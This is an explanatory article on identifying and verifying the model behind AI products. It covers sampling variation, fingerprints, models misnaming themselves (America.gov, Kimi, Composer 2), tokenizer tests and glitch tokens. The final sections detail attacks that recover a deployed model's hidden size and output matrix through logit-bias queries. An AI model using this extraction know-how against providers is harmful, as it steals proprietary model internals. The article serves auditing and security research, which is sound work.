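# Identifying the model behind an AI product from its answers

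## What an outsider can learn about the model behind an AI product

Many companies build AI products, such as chatbots and writing assistants, on a language model they did not train. They rent or download this *base model*, then add their own name and features. Often they do not say which model they chose. According to *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026), they want to be able to upgrade and customise freely, and to keep attackers from using tricks that work on one particular model. Some developers release the models themselves under codenames. In *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, Xi (2026) counted 20 such releases from nine vendors in 2025 and 2026. Other sellers name one model but serve a different one. Audits have found this among shadow APIs, which are unofficial resellers that claim to pass requests on to a well-known model but do not document how they do so.

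An outsider can investigate the model behind an AI product by sending queries and studying the replies. How much the replies reveal depends on what else sits between the model and the user, and on exactly what the outsider wants to know.

### From the weights to the chat window

Take an invented bank with a help chatbot on its website. A customer asks why a £12 fee has appeared on an account.

The model computes its reply from its *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training. The bank may have trained the base model further on old support conversations, producing a *derived model* with slightly different weights. Whoever runs the model may store the weights at lower numerical precision to save on hardware, which is called *quantization*. The operator also sets the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. A *system prompt*, a block of standing instructions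 such as "discuss only this bank's products", precedes every conversation. Other software searches the bank's fee schedule and inserts the matching passages before the customer's question. Filters check the incoming question and the outgoing reply.

A product may also use more than one model. *Invisible Traces* (Bhardwaj and Mishra, 2025) describes support chatbots in which a router sends easy questions to a small, fast model and harder ones to a larger model, and applications in which one model's output becomes the next one's input. Clean-up steps along the way can remove the repeated phrases and other patterns that would identify a model.

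The customer sees very little of this beyond the reply, perhaps a link to the fee schedule, and an occasional stock refusal from a filter. If the bank rents the model, it is also an outsider and may not see much more. Its software sends each query to an *endpoint*, a network address that returns the replies, and the supplier controls what happens behind that address. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list what can change there while the public model name stays the same: weights, system prompts, retrieval, misuse filters, sampling settings, hardware, and serving software.

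### Why the same query brings different replies

A component called the *tokenizer* cuts text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, a random draw picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and the calculation starts again. If z is a token's score and T the temperature, the probability of token i is

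p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through an example with a toy support agent that has only four possible next tokens, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
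| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, the agent starts by looking up the order in about 64 of 100 runs and starts some other way in the other 36. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a different start can lead to a quite different reply.

A single reply is one draw from the model's distribution and reveals little about it. A hundred replies to the same query reveal much more, which is why many methods repeat the same query. But the distribution also depends on temperature. In the table, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the first option from 64% to 45% without changing the model's weights. A tester who only counted replies could easily mistake this for a different model.

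Even with the temperature set to zero, which makes the software pick the top-scoring token every time, replies to the same prompt often differ. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes this to rounding. Servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which in turn affects the last digits of the sums. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks higher. Replies may also differ because the search step returns other documents or the router picks another model.

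### Fingerprints, watermarks and kinds of access

A *fingerprint* is a measurable pattern in a model's replies that distinguishes it from other models. A *probe* is a query sent to obtain a fingerprint, whether or not the answer is useful.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) show in *Stemma* how much the choice of questions matters. They first compared the answers of three models on 40 random multiple-choice exam questions. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct preferred the same option as Qwen-2.5-7B, the open model it is derived from, on 32 of them. Qwen3-1.7B, which they count as unrelated, did so on 21. Even unrelated models often agree, partly because many of them get the right answer. They then selected 40 questions on which Qwen-2.5-7B consistently gave a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely shared. On these, the derived model matched it 39 times and the unrelated one 10 times.

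Nobody planted those shared mistakes, whereas a *watermark* is a signal that someone deliberately puts into a model or its output, usually with a secret key for finding it again. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and criticizes the literature for not doing so. One paper calls a planted trigger with a set response a fingerprint, while another calls the same kind of thing a backdoor watermark. A watermark can give strong evidence, but only for models that their owner marked in advance. A fingerprint works on any model already in use, but its conclusions are probabilistic.

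The bank's customer has *black-box access*, which means they can send queries and read replies but cannot see the weights or the servers. *White-box access* includes the weights. Some endpoints fall in between and report log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods that compare weights directly are nearly perfect, and that black-box methods are clearly less reliable because replies are random and carry only part of the information in the weights.

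### Five questions that are easy to confuse

"Which model is this?" sounds like one question. Testers in fact ask at least five, and each calls for different material.

| Question | For the bank's chatbot | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Which model writes these replies? | A *candidate library*: recorded fingerprints of known models |
| Verification | The supplier promised model A. Is it A? | A *reference model*: a copy of A, or A's official endpoint |
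| Change detection | Is it the same as last month? | Earlier replies to the same probes |
| Lineage | Did someone make it by training model B further? | The suspected parent, B, and some unrelated models |
| Dilution | What share of requests goes to a model other than A? | A reference model and many queries, plus a library to name the other model |

A verification test may establish that the chatbot does not run on model A without showing what it does run on. Change detection does not require naming any model, and a positive result need not mean a new model. For two months in 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names at temperature zero and recorded the identifier that OpenAI attached to each reply to mark the configuration behind it. Across 69,600 replies, even the most stable name, a dated snapshot, returned 37 different identifiers. OpenAI does not document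 exactly what the identifier covers, so much of this variation may come from hardware and serving software. Still, a test that flagged every difference in configuration would report changes constantly.

Testing whether one model descends from another requires a comparison with unrelated models, because unrelated models also agree with each other, as the exam questions showed. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) measures how similar the suspect is to its supposed parent and to a set of control models, and infers descent only if the similarity to the parent is significantly higher. The controls should be the same kind of model as the supposed parent. If the parent is a French-language model that writes Python code, for example, the controls should be other French or Python models, since any two of those will resemble each other somewhat.

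In dilution, the supplier serves A most of the time and another model the rest. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, write this as a mixture, Q = (1 − ε)P + εR, where P is the distribution of replies from the promised model, R is that of the other model, and ε is the share of requests that the other model gets. When ε = 1, the promised model never answers, which is called *substitution*. Small shares are hard to detect. If the bank's supplier diverts a tenth of requests at random, the chance that none of 20 probes reaches the other model is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. On average, only two of the 20 will reach it, and those two replies must be distinguishable from A's ordinary variation.

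### Who asks, and what counts as the same model

Buyers want to know which model a product uses because price, capability and data-retention terms depend on the model and who serves it. Researchers want to know because they report their results under a model's name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, users noticed that it had become oddly agreeable, and the company reversed the change within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so anyone who had tested the model a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still held. Licensors want to find unauthorised copies, or products that break a ban on commercial use. Bhardwaj and Mishra note that security testers often start by identifying the model because it helps them craft later attacks. Regulators want to know whether the system on the market is the one that was audited.

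Licensors and regulators may mean different things by "the same model". A licensor wants a fingerprint that survives further training, quantization and a new system prompt, while a regulator may want one that changes when any of these changes the model's behavior. Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the French state body PEReN, argue in *FLIPS* that a regulator should track the *instance*, meaning the exact weights together with the system prompt and sampling settings. They tested the earlier identification tool LLMmap on models whose weights had been edited to remove safety refusals, and it generally reported the original model. That answer is correct for a licensor's purposes, but it is dangerous for a regulator because it doesn't reveal that the model has been altered.

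Defining "the same model" too narrowly can lead buyers to wrongly accuse honest suppliers. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied services that sell coding agents, which are programs that write and run code for a developer. The researchers served the model Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate set-ups, which differed in such things as the system prompt and whether reasoning mode (written-out working before the answer) was on. Six existing test methods each accused the honest service in at least one set-up, and three of them did so every time when reasoning was off. The researchers' own measurements also wrongly rejected 68.6% of honest audits when they compared the service only with the default set-up. The figure fell to 1.4% when they accepted a match with any of the nine.

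Loosening the test would not have helped, because three of the legitimate set-ups behaved less like the default than three derived models did. Any tolerance wide enough to accept those set-ups would also have accepted the derived models. The problem is worst where the supplier controls the prompt and settings, as with coding agents or the bank's chatbot. It is smaller for a developer who queries a plain endpoint and controls most of these things. The remedy also assumes that the tester has a list of the permitted set-ups, which the bank's customers would not have.

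### Closed sets, open sets and errors

Suppose a tester has fingerprints of models A, B and C, but the bank's chatbot runs on D, which came out last week. *Closed-set identification* assumes that the true model is among those fingerprinted and returns the best match, so it will wrongly name A, B or C. *Open-set identification* also allows the answer "none of these".

A method that can answer "unknown" can also reject correct matches. Li and colleagues' method named the right model out of 27 candidates 80.6% of the time in a closed-set test. For open-set use, they accept the best match only if it beats the runner-up by a set margin. A wider margin rejects more unknown models, but also more correct matches. Richardeau and colleagues found a very large gap between closed-set and open-set identification for instances. With all 237 instances in the library, their method identified the right one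 77% of the time using 32 queries. When they left out a tenth of the instances, it flagged 41% of the samples from missing instances as unknown, and only 23% of its "unknown" verdicts were right. This test is harder than spotting an unfamiliar base model, because most of the missing instances had a near-twin in the library that differed in one respect, such as the system prompt. Xi's protocol for anonymous models treats "cannot attribute" as a proper result, which seems wise given these error rates.

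Two error rates matter for verification. The *false positive rate* is the share of endpoints serving the advertised model that the test wrongly flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of endpoints serving a substitute that it wrongly passes. Suppose 20 of 200 endpoints serve a substitute, and a test has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10%. The test flags 18 of the 20 substitutes and 9 of the other 180 endpoints, so a third of its 27 flags are wrong. If only 4 of the 200 served a substitute, the same test would flag 3 or 4 of them and about 10 of the others, so nearly three in four flags would be wrong.

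## The America.gov chatbot: what a model's statement about itself is worth

The simplest way to find out which model a product uses is to ask the product. On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about federal services using information from about 29,000 government websites. According to the site, it does not publish a model name. One user pressed the chatbot for the name and posted a screenshot of its reply, "I am Qwen". Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, so if the reply was right, the US government was using a Chinese model to answer its citizens' questions.

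### What became known about the models

Joe Gebbia, the US chief design officer, told the broadcaster CNBC that the site runs on two American models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google confirmed its part in a blog post. *America.gov* (Blanco, 2026) notes that Grok's developer did not answer CNBC's request for comment, so Gebbia's statement is the only evidence of Grok's role. No public source explains how the site divides work between the two models.

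None of this settles whether the chatbot used Qwen. Gebbia gave the interview shortly before the site opened, so he can't have been responding to the screenshot, and naming two models doesn't rule out a third. Qwen may have handled some requests, for example if a router sent them to it, or Gemini or Grok may have wrongly identified itself as Qwen. The user may also have steered the chatbot towards the name earlier in the conversation, or edited the screenshot.

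Asking again the next day might not have helped, because the chatbot was changing by the hour. Stan reports that it answered an Associated Press question about the 2020 election, then began refusing "political questions" while President Trump was still speaking at the launch. It also had at least one odd reply that looks planted. Anyone who typed "play Minecraft" got a bureaucratic rewrite of the poem that ends the game, so a strange answer can come from the operator's text as well as from the model.

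The number of people asking also matters. Suppose a chatbot unrelated to Qwen names Qwen as its model once in 1,000 replies, and 5,000 people ask. The chance that at least one of them sees that answer is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. That person posts a screenshot, and nobody posts the dull answers. So a single screenshot is about as likely to appear whether or not the product runs on Qwen.

### Where the name comes from

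A language model cannot look up its name in its own weights. It generates a name as it generates any other text, token by token, based on its training and the text of the conversation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says language models can simulate a vast range of characters, including the assistant that users talk to. On this view, the name belongs to the character, and several things influence which character answers.

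One is identity training, in which developers include examples that answer "Who are you?" with the official name. This is probably why most models answer correctly most of the time. But a model tends to give whichever name was trained in last, so a company that builds a derived model can hide the base model by teaching it a new name. Even training that has nothing to do with names can weaken the old one. In *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, a study of how training text affects claimed identity, further training on 1,000 human-written answers made GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 give their own names much less often. A product's failure to mention its base model is therefore weak evidence about what that model is.

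A system prompt can lead a model to identify itself by whatever name the operator writes there, even if that name is wrong. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, when asked, disclosed a system prompt that began "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." The name was correct in this case, but a reseller could put the same line in front of any other model.

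Web text can lead a model to misidentify itself as a famous chatbot. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* (Zhong, 2026) reports that the training text for OLMo-3, an open model, contains 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT and 65,831 of DeepSeek. Before OLMo-3-32B was trained to act as an assistant, its replies to questions about its identity named a GPT model 25.6% of the time and Claude 4.0% of the time.

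Training a model on another model's outputs can make it wrongly identify itself as that other model, even when the outputs contain no names. Zhong collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several "teacher" models and removed every item that mentioned an AI model or company. After training on the remaining answers from Claude Sonnet 4, OLMo-3-32B answered as Claude in 52.8% of replies, compared with 2.8% after training on human-written answers to the same kind of questions. After training on GPT-4o's answers, it answered as GPT in 70.5% of replies, compared with 45.5% after training on the human-written answers.

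This seems to happen because the model has read a good deal of Claude's writing on the web, usually with the name attached, so training it to write that way also leads it to use the name. Zhong tested this by rewriting the Claude answers in a crude "caveman" style. That removed nearly all of the effect in two of three models, though DeepSeek-V3.1 kept almost half of it. The trained models also tended to name older, better-known models from the teacher's family, so the version given in such a reply is even less reliable than the family. Zhong ran each set-up only once, and the method had little effect on some finished assistants, perhaps because their developers had trained them more firmly to give their own names.

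Style is only part of the explanation, however. In the follow-up study, *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, the researchers had one model write answers in imitation of another, then trained a third model on those answers, in 36 combinations. The trained models picked up some of the imitated style, but on average their claims to be the imitated model rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Their claims to be the model that wrote the answers stayed 17.7 points above the level after training on human-written answers. The researchers don't know what causes the trained models to pick up the writer's name.

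Such training may be common. According to *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026), Anthropic alleged in September 2026 that the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had trained models on millions of Claude's replies. But a model's giving the wrong name for itself can't prove such an allegation, since training on ordinary web text can lead it to give the same name.

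### How often models give the wrong name

Researchers have studied the problem for some years. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) called it "identity confusion" and distinguished wrong answers about a model's own identity from related errors, such as naming the wrong creator or linking to another company's documentation.

*Who do LLMs self identify as* is the broadest measurement, covering 190 models. The researchers asked each model eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", five times in each of eight languages, for 320 replies per model. A hidden system prompt would have spoiled the results, so they first sent each provider a single word such as "hi" and checked how many input tokens the provider counted. A count above about ten meant the provider had added its own text, so they excluded it.

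About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once. The median model did so in under 1% of replies (at most about three out of 320), but 8% of replies across all models were wrong, so a minority of models evidently produces most of the errors. *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, an earlier and smaller sweep of 102 models, reports error rates of 77% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, 39% for Kimi K2.5 and 16% for DeepSeek V3, while 64 models made no such error. That sweep had to exclude Grok 4 and 4.1, versions of one of the two models named for America.gov, because every available provider added hidden instructions.

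Error rates also varied by language, and in the larger sweep they were lowest in English and highest in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, whereas the Qwen2.5 models often gave them in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. Some models consistently gave the same wrong name. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude at least 95% of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of replies, but those names covered more than a dozen identities.

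The second test in *Who do LLMs self identify as* is the most relevant to the screenshot. Models were asked "Are you ChatGPT?", "Are you Claude?" and so on, for ten real names and three invented ones. They agreed most widely to "Are you Qwen?" and almost never to Mistral or Llama. When no name was suggested, most wrong answers were ChatGPT or Claude. An unprompted "Qwen" is therefore fairly unusual, but a "Qwen" that the user suggested first is very weak evidence of which model is answering.

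These error rates may overstate the problem for someone trying to identify a base model, because the sweep counted any name outside the model's official family as wrong. If a company trains Qwen further and sells the result under a new name, the reply "I am Qwen" counts as an error even though it correctly identifies the base model.

### Kimi, Claude and borrowed identities

In July 2026 users reported that Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot AI, was introducing itself as Claude. Berczi and Kim (2026), in *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, asked it and six other models who they were, ten times each, with an empty system prompt. On 17 July Kimi K3 answered "Kimi" six times and "Claude" four times, and no other model gave a false name. With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of "Claude" answers is wide, from about 17% to 69%. Berczi and Kim also cite a study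 by Ryan Greenblatt in which most of the "Claude" answers came from a single phrasing of the question.

By 20 July the effect had disappeared. The same endpoint answered "Kimi" ten times out of ten, and Claude did not appear in any of 40 new replies. Berczi and Kim suspect that Moonshot had fixed it on its servers. Anyone who first checked the reports that week would not have seen the effect, but that would not have shown that the earlier reports were false.

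They then added one line to the system prompt, such as "You are Claude", to see whether each model would take on a false identity. In 29 of 38 pairings of a model with a false name, the model gave that name at least 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered as Kimi in all ten runs. Models also changed their stated knowledge cutoff to match the false name, so asking about the cutoff is not an independent check.

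Kimi itself accepted false names least often. When told that it was Claude, it agreed in five of ten runs. RedUSERS's *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (2026) reports three of ten for ChatGPT and two of ten for DeepSeek. Qwen3-235B accepted Claude ten times, ChatGPT twice and DeepSeek never. Berczi and Kim suggest that developers may specifically train out "I am ChatGPT" because it has been such a common slip, and leave other false names untouched. Qwen's results are therefore not necessarily evidence of a special link to Claude.

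Kimi's writing style suggests that its endpoint was not simply passing requests to Claude. In the researchers' honesty tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of replies, while Kimi used them in 11%. This is a rough check because the researchers picked the phrases by hand, but it shows how a second kind of evidence can correct an identification based on the name a model gives.

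A false name can also change a model's political answers and style. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 gave uncensored answers to 17% of questions on topics sensitive in China. With "You are Claude" in the system prompt, the figure rose to 85%, and GLM also used more phrases typical of Claude. A tester who relied on political answers or style could have wrongly concluded that the underlying model had changed.

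### The Federal Register's search tool

Thirteen days before America.gov opened, a different government website was found to be using Qwen, and the evidence did not depend on a chatbot's statement about itself. The Federal Register, which publishes proposed federal regulations, had a search tool for public comments, and Qwen's name appeared on the page. The site removed the tool on 16 September 2026, around the time posts about it appeared on social media. Reuters reviewed screenshots and an archived copy of the site's source code, according to the story carried by AsiaOne, *US government website used AI search tool from China* (2026). The National Archives, which runs the site, did not respond to a request for comment.

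The label and the code are stronger evidence than the chatbot's answer because people who built the tool wrote them and presumably knew which model they had connected. The archived copy also remained available after the tool was removed, so a reporter could examine it. A chatbot can name the wrong model and still work, and the site keeps no record of its reply.

But Reuters could not establish when the tool had first appeared. Senator Mark Warner said the risk depended on whether data had left the government's systems for ones that Alibaba controls. Knowing that the model is Qwen doesn't settle this, because anyone can download Qwen and run it on their own servers.

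The episode affects how to read the America.gov screenshot. It makes Qwen more plausible, since one federal website had just used it. But it also gave users a reason to suspect Qwen and ask the new chatbot whether it was Qwen, which is the kind of question models are most likely to answer with a false yes.

### When a name is a useful lead

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a product runs on Qwen. Suppose also that Qwen names itself in 90% of replies to a neutral question, and other models claim to be Qwen in 1%. A single "I am Qwen" then raises the chance from 10% to about 91%. If the tester instead asks "Are you Qwen?", and Qwen still says yes 90% of the time but other models say yes 30% of the time, a yes raises the chance only to 25%. These figures are invented, but they show why any screenshot should come with the wording of the question and everything the user typed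 before it.

A name is worth following up when it appears repeatedly in fresh conversations, nobody suggested it, and the operator had no motive to plant it. Repetition helps rule out random errors but not a stable false identity like Kimi K2.5's, so a repeated "Claude" may point to a source of training text instead of the base model. Motive matters because the operator can insert a name in the system prompt. A reseller who promises Claude has good reason to insert "You are Claude", so a model's claim to be Claude is almost no evidence that the customer is getting it. The builders of America.gov had no obvious reason to insert "You are Qwen".

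The screenshot therefore passes the test of motive, but it fails the other two because it shows only one reply, to a user who was pressing for an answer. A better approach on launch day would have been to open perhaps 20 new conversations, ask a neutral question in each, and suggest an invented model name in some others to see how readily the chatbot agreed. If it had kept answering "Qwen", the next step would have been to compare its other answers with those of Qwen, Gemini and Grok.

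## Cursor's Composer 2: leaked names, tokenizers and other technical traces

Six months before the Federal Register's page revealed its use of Qwen, a similar slip exposed the model behind a popular coding tool. On 19 March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, released Composer 2, a model that writes and edits code inside the editor. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) notes that the launch post gave prices and benchmark scores but named no base model. Within hours a developer found that the base model was Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI.

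Users had also wondered about earlier Cursor models. In October 2025, someone asked the Cursor researcher Sasha Rush whether the first Composer was a fine-tune of an open model. Rush answered that the company's focus was on reinforcement learning, a reply that the blogger Willison (2025) called evasive. Rush did flatly deny a rumour that Cheetah, a preview model, was based on Grok. If that denial was true, users had already guessed wrong at least once.

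### The name in the traffic

The developer, who posts as Fynn, set up a debug proxy. This is a program on the user's own computer that the editor's traffic passes through on its way out, so the user can read it. According to VentureBeat, one outgoing request asked for this model:

`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

Anysphere makes Cursor, and "k2p5" is evidently K2.5. "RL" usually stands for reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. "0317" is probably 17 March, two days before the launch, and "fast" fits the quicker of the two versions Cursor sold. "s515" may be a step in the training run, but that is a guess.

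By itself, the identifier showed that the editor requested a model named after Kimi K2.5. The name is good evidence because the people who built the product chose it, as with the label on the Federal Register's page. It is also more specific than anything a tester could infer from replies, since it gives the version, the type of training and probably the date. But the weights behind a name can change, and the identifier doesn't show how much of Kimi's behavior remained after the extra training.

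Fynn was also lucky that this kind of interception worked, because Cursor had blocked it in Composer 1.5 and soon blocked it again. It wouldn't work on most web products, where the company's server chooses the model and the user's computer never handles the name. Because Fynn's computer did handle the name, he strictly speaking had more than black-box access.

### The tokenizer and the confirmations

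Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, then examined Composer 2's tokenizer and found it identical to Kimi's. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* quotes Du's conclusion that the model was "almost certainly the result of further fine-tuning of our model". The tokenizer match alone doesn't support that much confidence, since another developer could train a model from scratch with Kimi's tokenizer. The match was convincing because Fynn had already found the identifier, and the two could hardly both point to Kimi by accident.

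Du also asked publicly why Cursor wasn't respecting the licence or paying fees. But Moonshot's official account soon congratulated Cursor and explained that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorized commercial partnership (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). Du had identified the model correctly but was apparently wrong to suggest that Cursor lacked permission. Neither the name nor the tokenizer could have shown whether Cursor had a licence. VentureBeat still questions whether Cursor had met the licence's attribution requirement at launch.

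Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed the base model within hours, and the co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) then named the base as Kimi K2.5. Cursor's research team had compared candidate models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, on coding knowledge and on keeping track of a program's state, and had also considered how efficiently each would run. Both companies agree on the base, so there is little doubt about it. VentureBeat credits Fynn with the discovery, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees.

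### Token counts, step by step

Du's public posts do not explain how he examined the tokenizer, but an outsider can do it with ordinary queries. Developers usually build a tokenizer before they train the model, by repeatedly joining fragments of text that often occur together, so its vocabulary depends on the text and rules they use. OpenAI's cl100k_base, the tokenizer of GPT-4, splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, while Qwen2.5's tokenizer makes every digit a separate token. Qwen2.5's tokenizer also has a single token for the Chinese greeting 你好, which cl100k_base splits into two.

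Many endpoints report how many input tokens each request used, because customers pay by the token. That number includes any hidden system prompt, which is how the survey of 190 models detected such prompts. If H is the length of the hidden text and t(s) the length of the tester's string s, the endpoint reports

N(s) = H + t(s)

The tester first sends a fixed short prompt, such as "hi", and then subtracts its count from every later one:

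N(s) − N("hi") = t(s) − t("hi")

H cancels out, so the tester doesn't need to know the hidden prompt's contents or length. The table below uses two real tokenizers, but the endpoint and its counts are invented.

| String | Tokens in GPT-4 | Tokens in Qwen2.5 | Endpoint reports | Increase over "hi" | GPT-4 predicts | Qwen2.5 predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hi | 1 | 1 | 213 | – | – | – |
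| hello world | 2 | 2 | 214 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 你好 | 2 | 1 | 213 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1234567890 | 4 | 10 | 222 | 9 | 3 | 9 |

"Hello world" can't distinguish the two tokenizers, but it can be used to check that the subtraction works. The Chinese greeting and the number both fit Qwen2.5 and rule out GPT-4. A real test would use dozens of strings, including indented code, emoji and rare words in several languages, and the tester would compare the results with every public tokenizer. If none fits, the tester should answer "unknown".

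The subtraction fails if the hidden text changes between requests, for example because the product inserts search results. Sending "hi" several times will reveal some of this variation. Longer strings also help because they increase the difference in token counts between tokenizers. A hundred lines of ten digits each take about 600 more tokens in Qwen2.5 than in GPT-4, a larger difference than a changing date or username could cause.

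Some endpoints report no token counts, and a dishonest reseller could fake them with the tokenizer of the model it claims to serve. A tester who can limit reply length can instead ask the model to repeat "1234567890" and allow only one token. GPT-4 would normally return "123", and Qwen2.5 would return "1". The reseller would then have to alter the replies as well as the token counts. The test needs a length setting, so a customer typing into a bank's chat window couldn't use it.

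### Tokens that a model cannot repeat

A fragment that is common in the text used to build the tokenizer gets its own token. If that fragment is almost absent from the text used to train the model, the model never learns what the token stands for. Researchers call these *undertrained* or *glitch* tokens. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with its own token in the GPT-2 and GPT-3 vocabulary. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that when they asked GPT-3 models to repeat it, some output an unrelated word such as "distribute".

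In 2024 Sander Land and Max Bartolo published *Fishing for Magikarp*, which describes a systematic way to find such tokens in open models. They look for tokens whose stored vectors resemble those of tokens the model has never seen, then check the suspects by asking the model to repeat them. A tester can then ask an unknown endpoint to copy each string on the resulting list exactly, along with equally strange strings made of ordinary tokens as controls, and see which ones it fails to copy.

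Users have applied this to models released for testing under codenames. In April 2025 one such model, Quasar Alpha, appeared on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Users reported that it mishandled a stock Chinese web phrase, roughly "leave something for the owner", as GPT-4o did, and they took this as a sign that OpenAI had made it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 later that month, and OpenRouter said that Quasar Alpha had been an early version. The phrase had correctly indicated the developer, but users couldn't have used it to identify the model as GPT-4.1, which didn't yet exist under that name.

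Glitch tokens can reveal slightly more than token counts, because two models with the same tokenizer but different training text will have trouble with different tokens. Glitch tokens probably also persist through a lot of further training. Composer 2's extra pretraining used mostly code, so a token from Chinese web pages that Kimi had never learned would have remained rare. But a derived model may learn to handle some of its parent's glitch tokens, and a small model may fail to copy a long string because it is bad at copying in general. One failure is therefore weak evidence, while ten failures on a list of 12, with none among the controls, would be much stronger.

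### Why a match shows a family

A model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. If a developer changes the tokenizer, these lists no longer correspond to the right tokens, and the model needs expensive retraining, so nearly all developers who build on an existing model keep its tokenizer. A product whose tokenizer matches Kimi's could therefore be running Kimi K2.5, Composer 2, or any other model trained from Kimi.

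Tokenizers from unrelated developers can also share tokens. The Qwen team started from cl100k_base when it built its own vocabulary, and Meta took about 100,000 of Llama 3's tokens from an OpenAI tokenizer. Many English phrases therefore give the same token count in all of them, so the choice of test strings matters a lot.

A tokenizer mismatch is usually more informative than a match. If a reseller promises GPT-4 but the endpoint splits "1234567890" into ten tokens, the customer is almost certainly getting a different model. Token tests can't detect the substitution if the reseller serves a cheaper model with the same tokenizer as GPT-4.

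### The geometry of log-probabilities

Log-probabilities can identify one particular model, if the endpoint reports enough of them. The reason lies in the last step of the calculation. Before choosing a token, the model has compressed everything it has computed about the text into a *hidden vector*, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. It then multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix to get every token's score, or *logit*. With h for the hidden vector, W for the matrix and z for the logits,

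z = Wh

If h has d numbers and the vocabulary has v tokens, W has v rows and d columns. Every possible z is a weighted sum of the same d columns, so the logits stay within a flat region, or *subspace*, of at most d dimensions inside the full v-dimensional space. Turning logits into log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every logit, which adds at most one more dimension.

In a toy model, the hidden vector has two numbers, a and b, and the four tokens have the scores a, b, a + b and a − b. Whatever the prompt, the third and fourth scores add up to twice the first. Converting scores to log-probabilities subtracts the same number c from each score, which takes 2c from both sides, so the rule still holds. With a = 2 and b = 1, the four log-probabilities are about −1.49, −2.49, −0.49 and −2.49. The last two add up to −2.98, which is twice −1.49. A toy model with a different W would follow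 a different rule.

A real model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers has about 96,000 independent rules of this kind. Training sets W, so separately trained models have different rules, and an output from one almost certainly won't satisfy another's. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) showed that a single complete output is enough to identify its source. The tester must first map each candidate's subspace, from its weights or from a few thousand of its outputs.

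The same outputs reveal d. The tester collects complete outputs for many prompts and counts how many are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The count rises with each new prompt until it reaches the dimension of the subspace, then stops. Finlayson and colleagues used this method to estimate that the hidden vector of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo had about 4,096 numbers, for less than $1,000 in queries.

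OpenAI's endpoint reported only the few most likely tokens, but in early 2024 it also let customers raise or lower the score of any token. A tester could raise an unlikely token's score until the token appeared in the list, then read its log-probability and correct for the known change. Repeating this for other tokens filled in the whole vector. Once the tester had mapped the subspace, a few thousand values were enough to calculate the rest.

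Carlini, Paleka and colleagues found the same weakness independently and published *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* in 2024. For under $20, they recovered the whole matrix W, up to a change of coordinates, from two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and confirmed that their hidden vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers respectively. They also found the exact size of gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden vectors but withheld it at OpenAI's request. OpenAI and Google both changed their endpoints in response.

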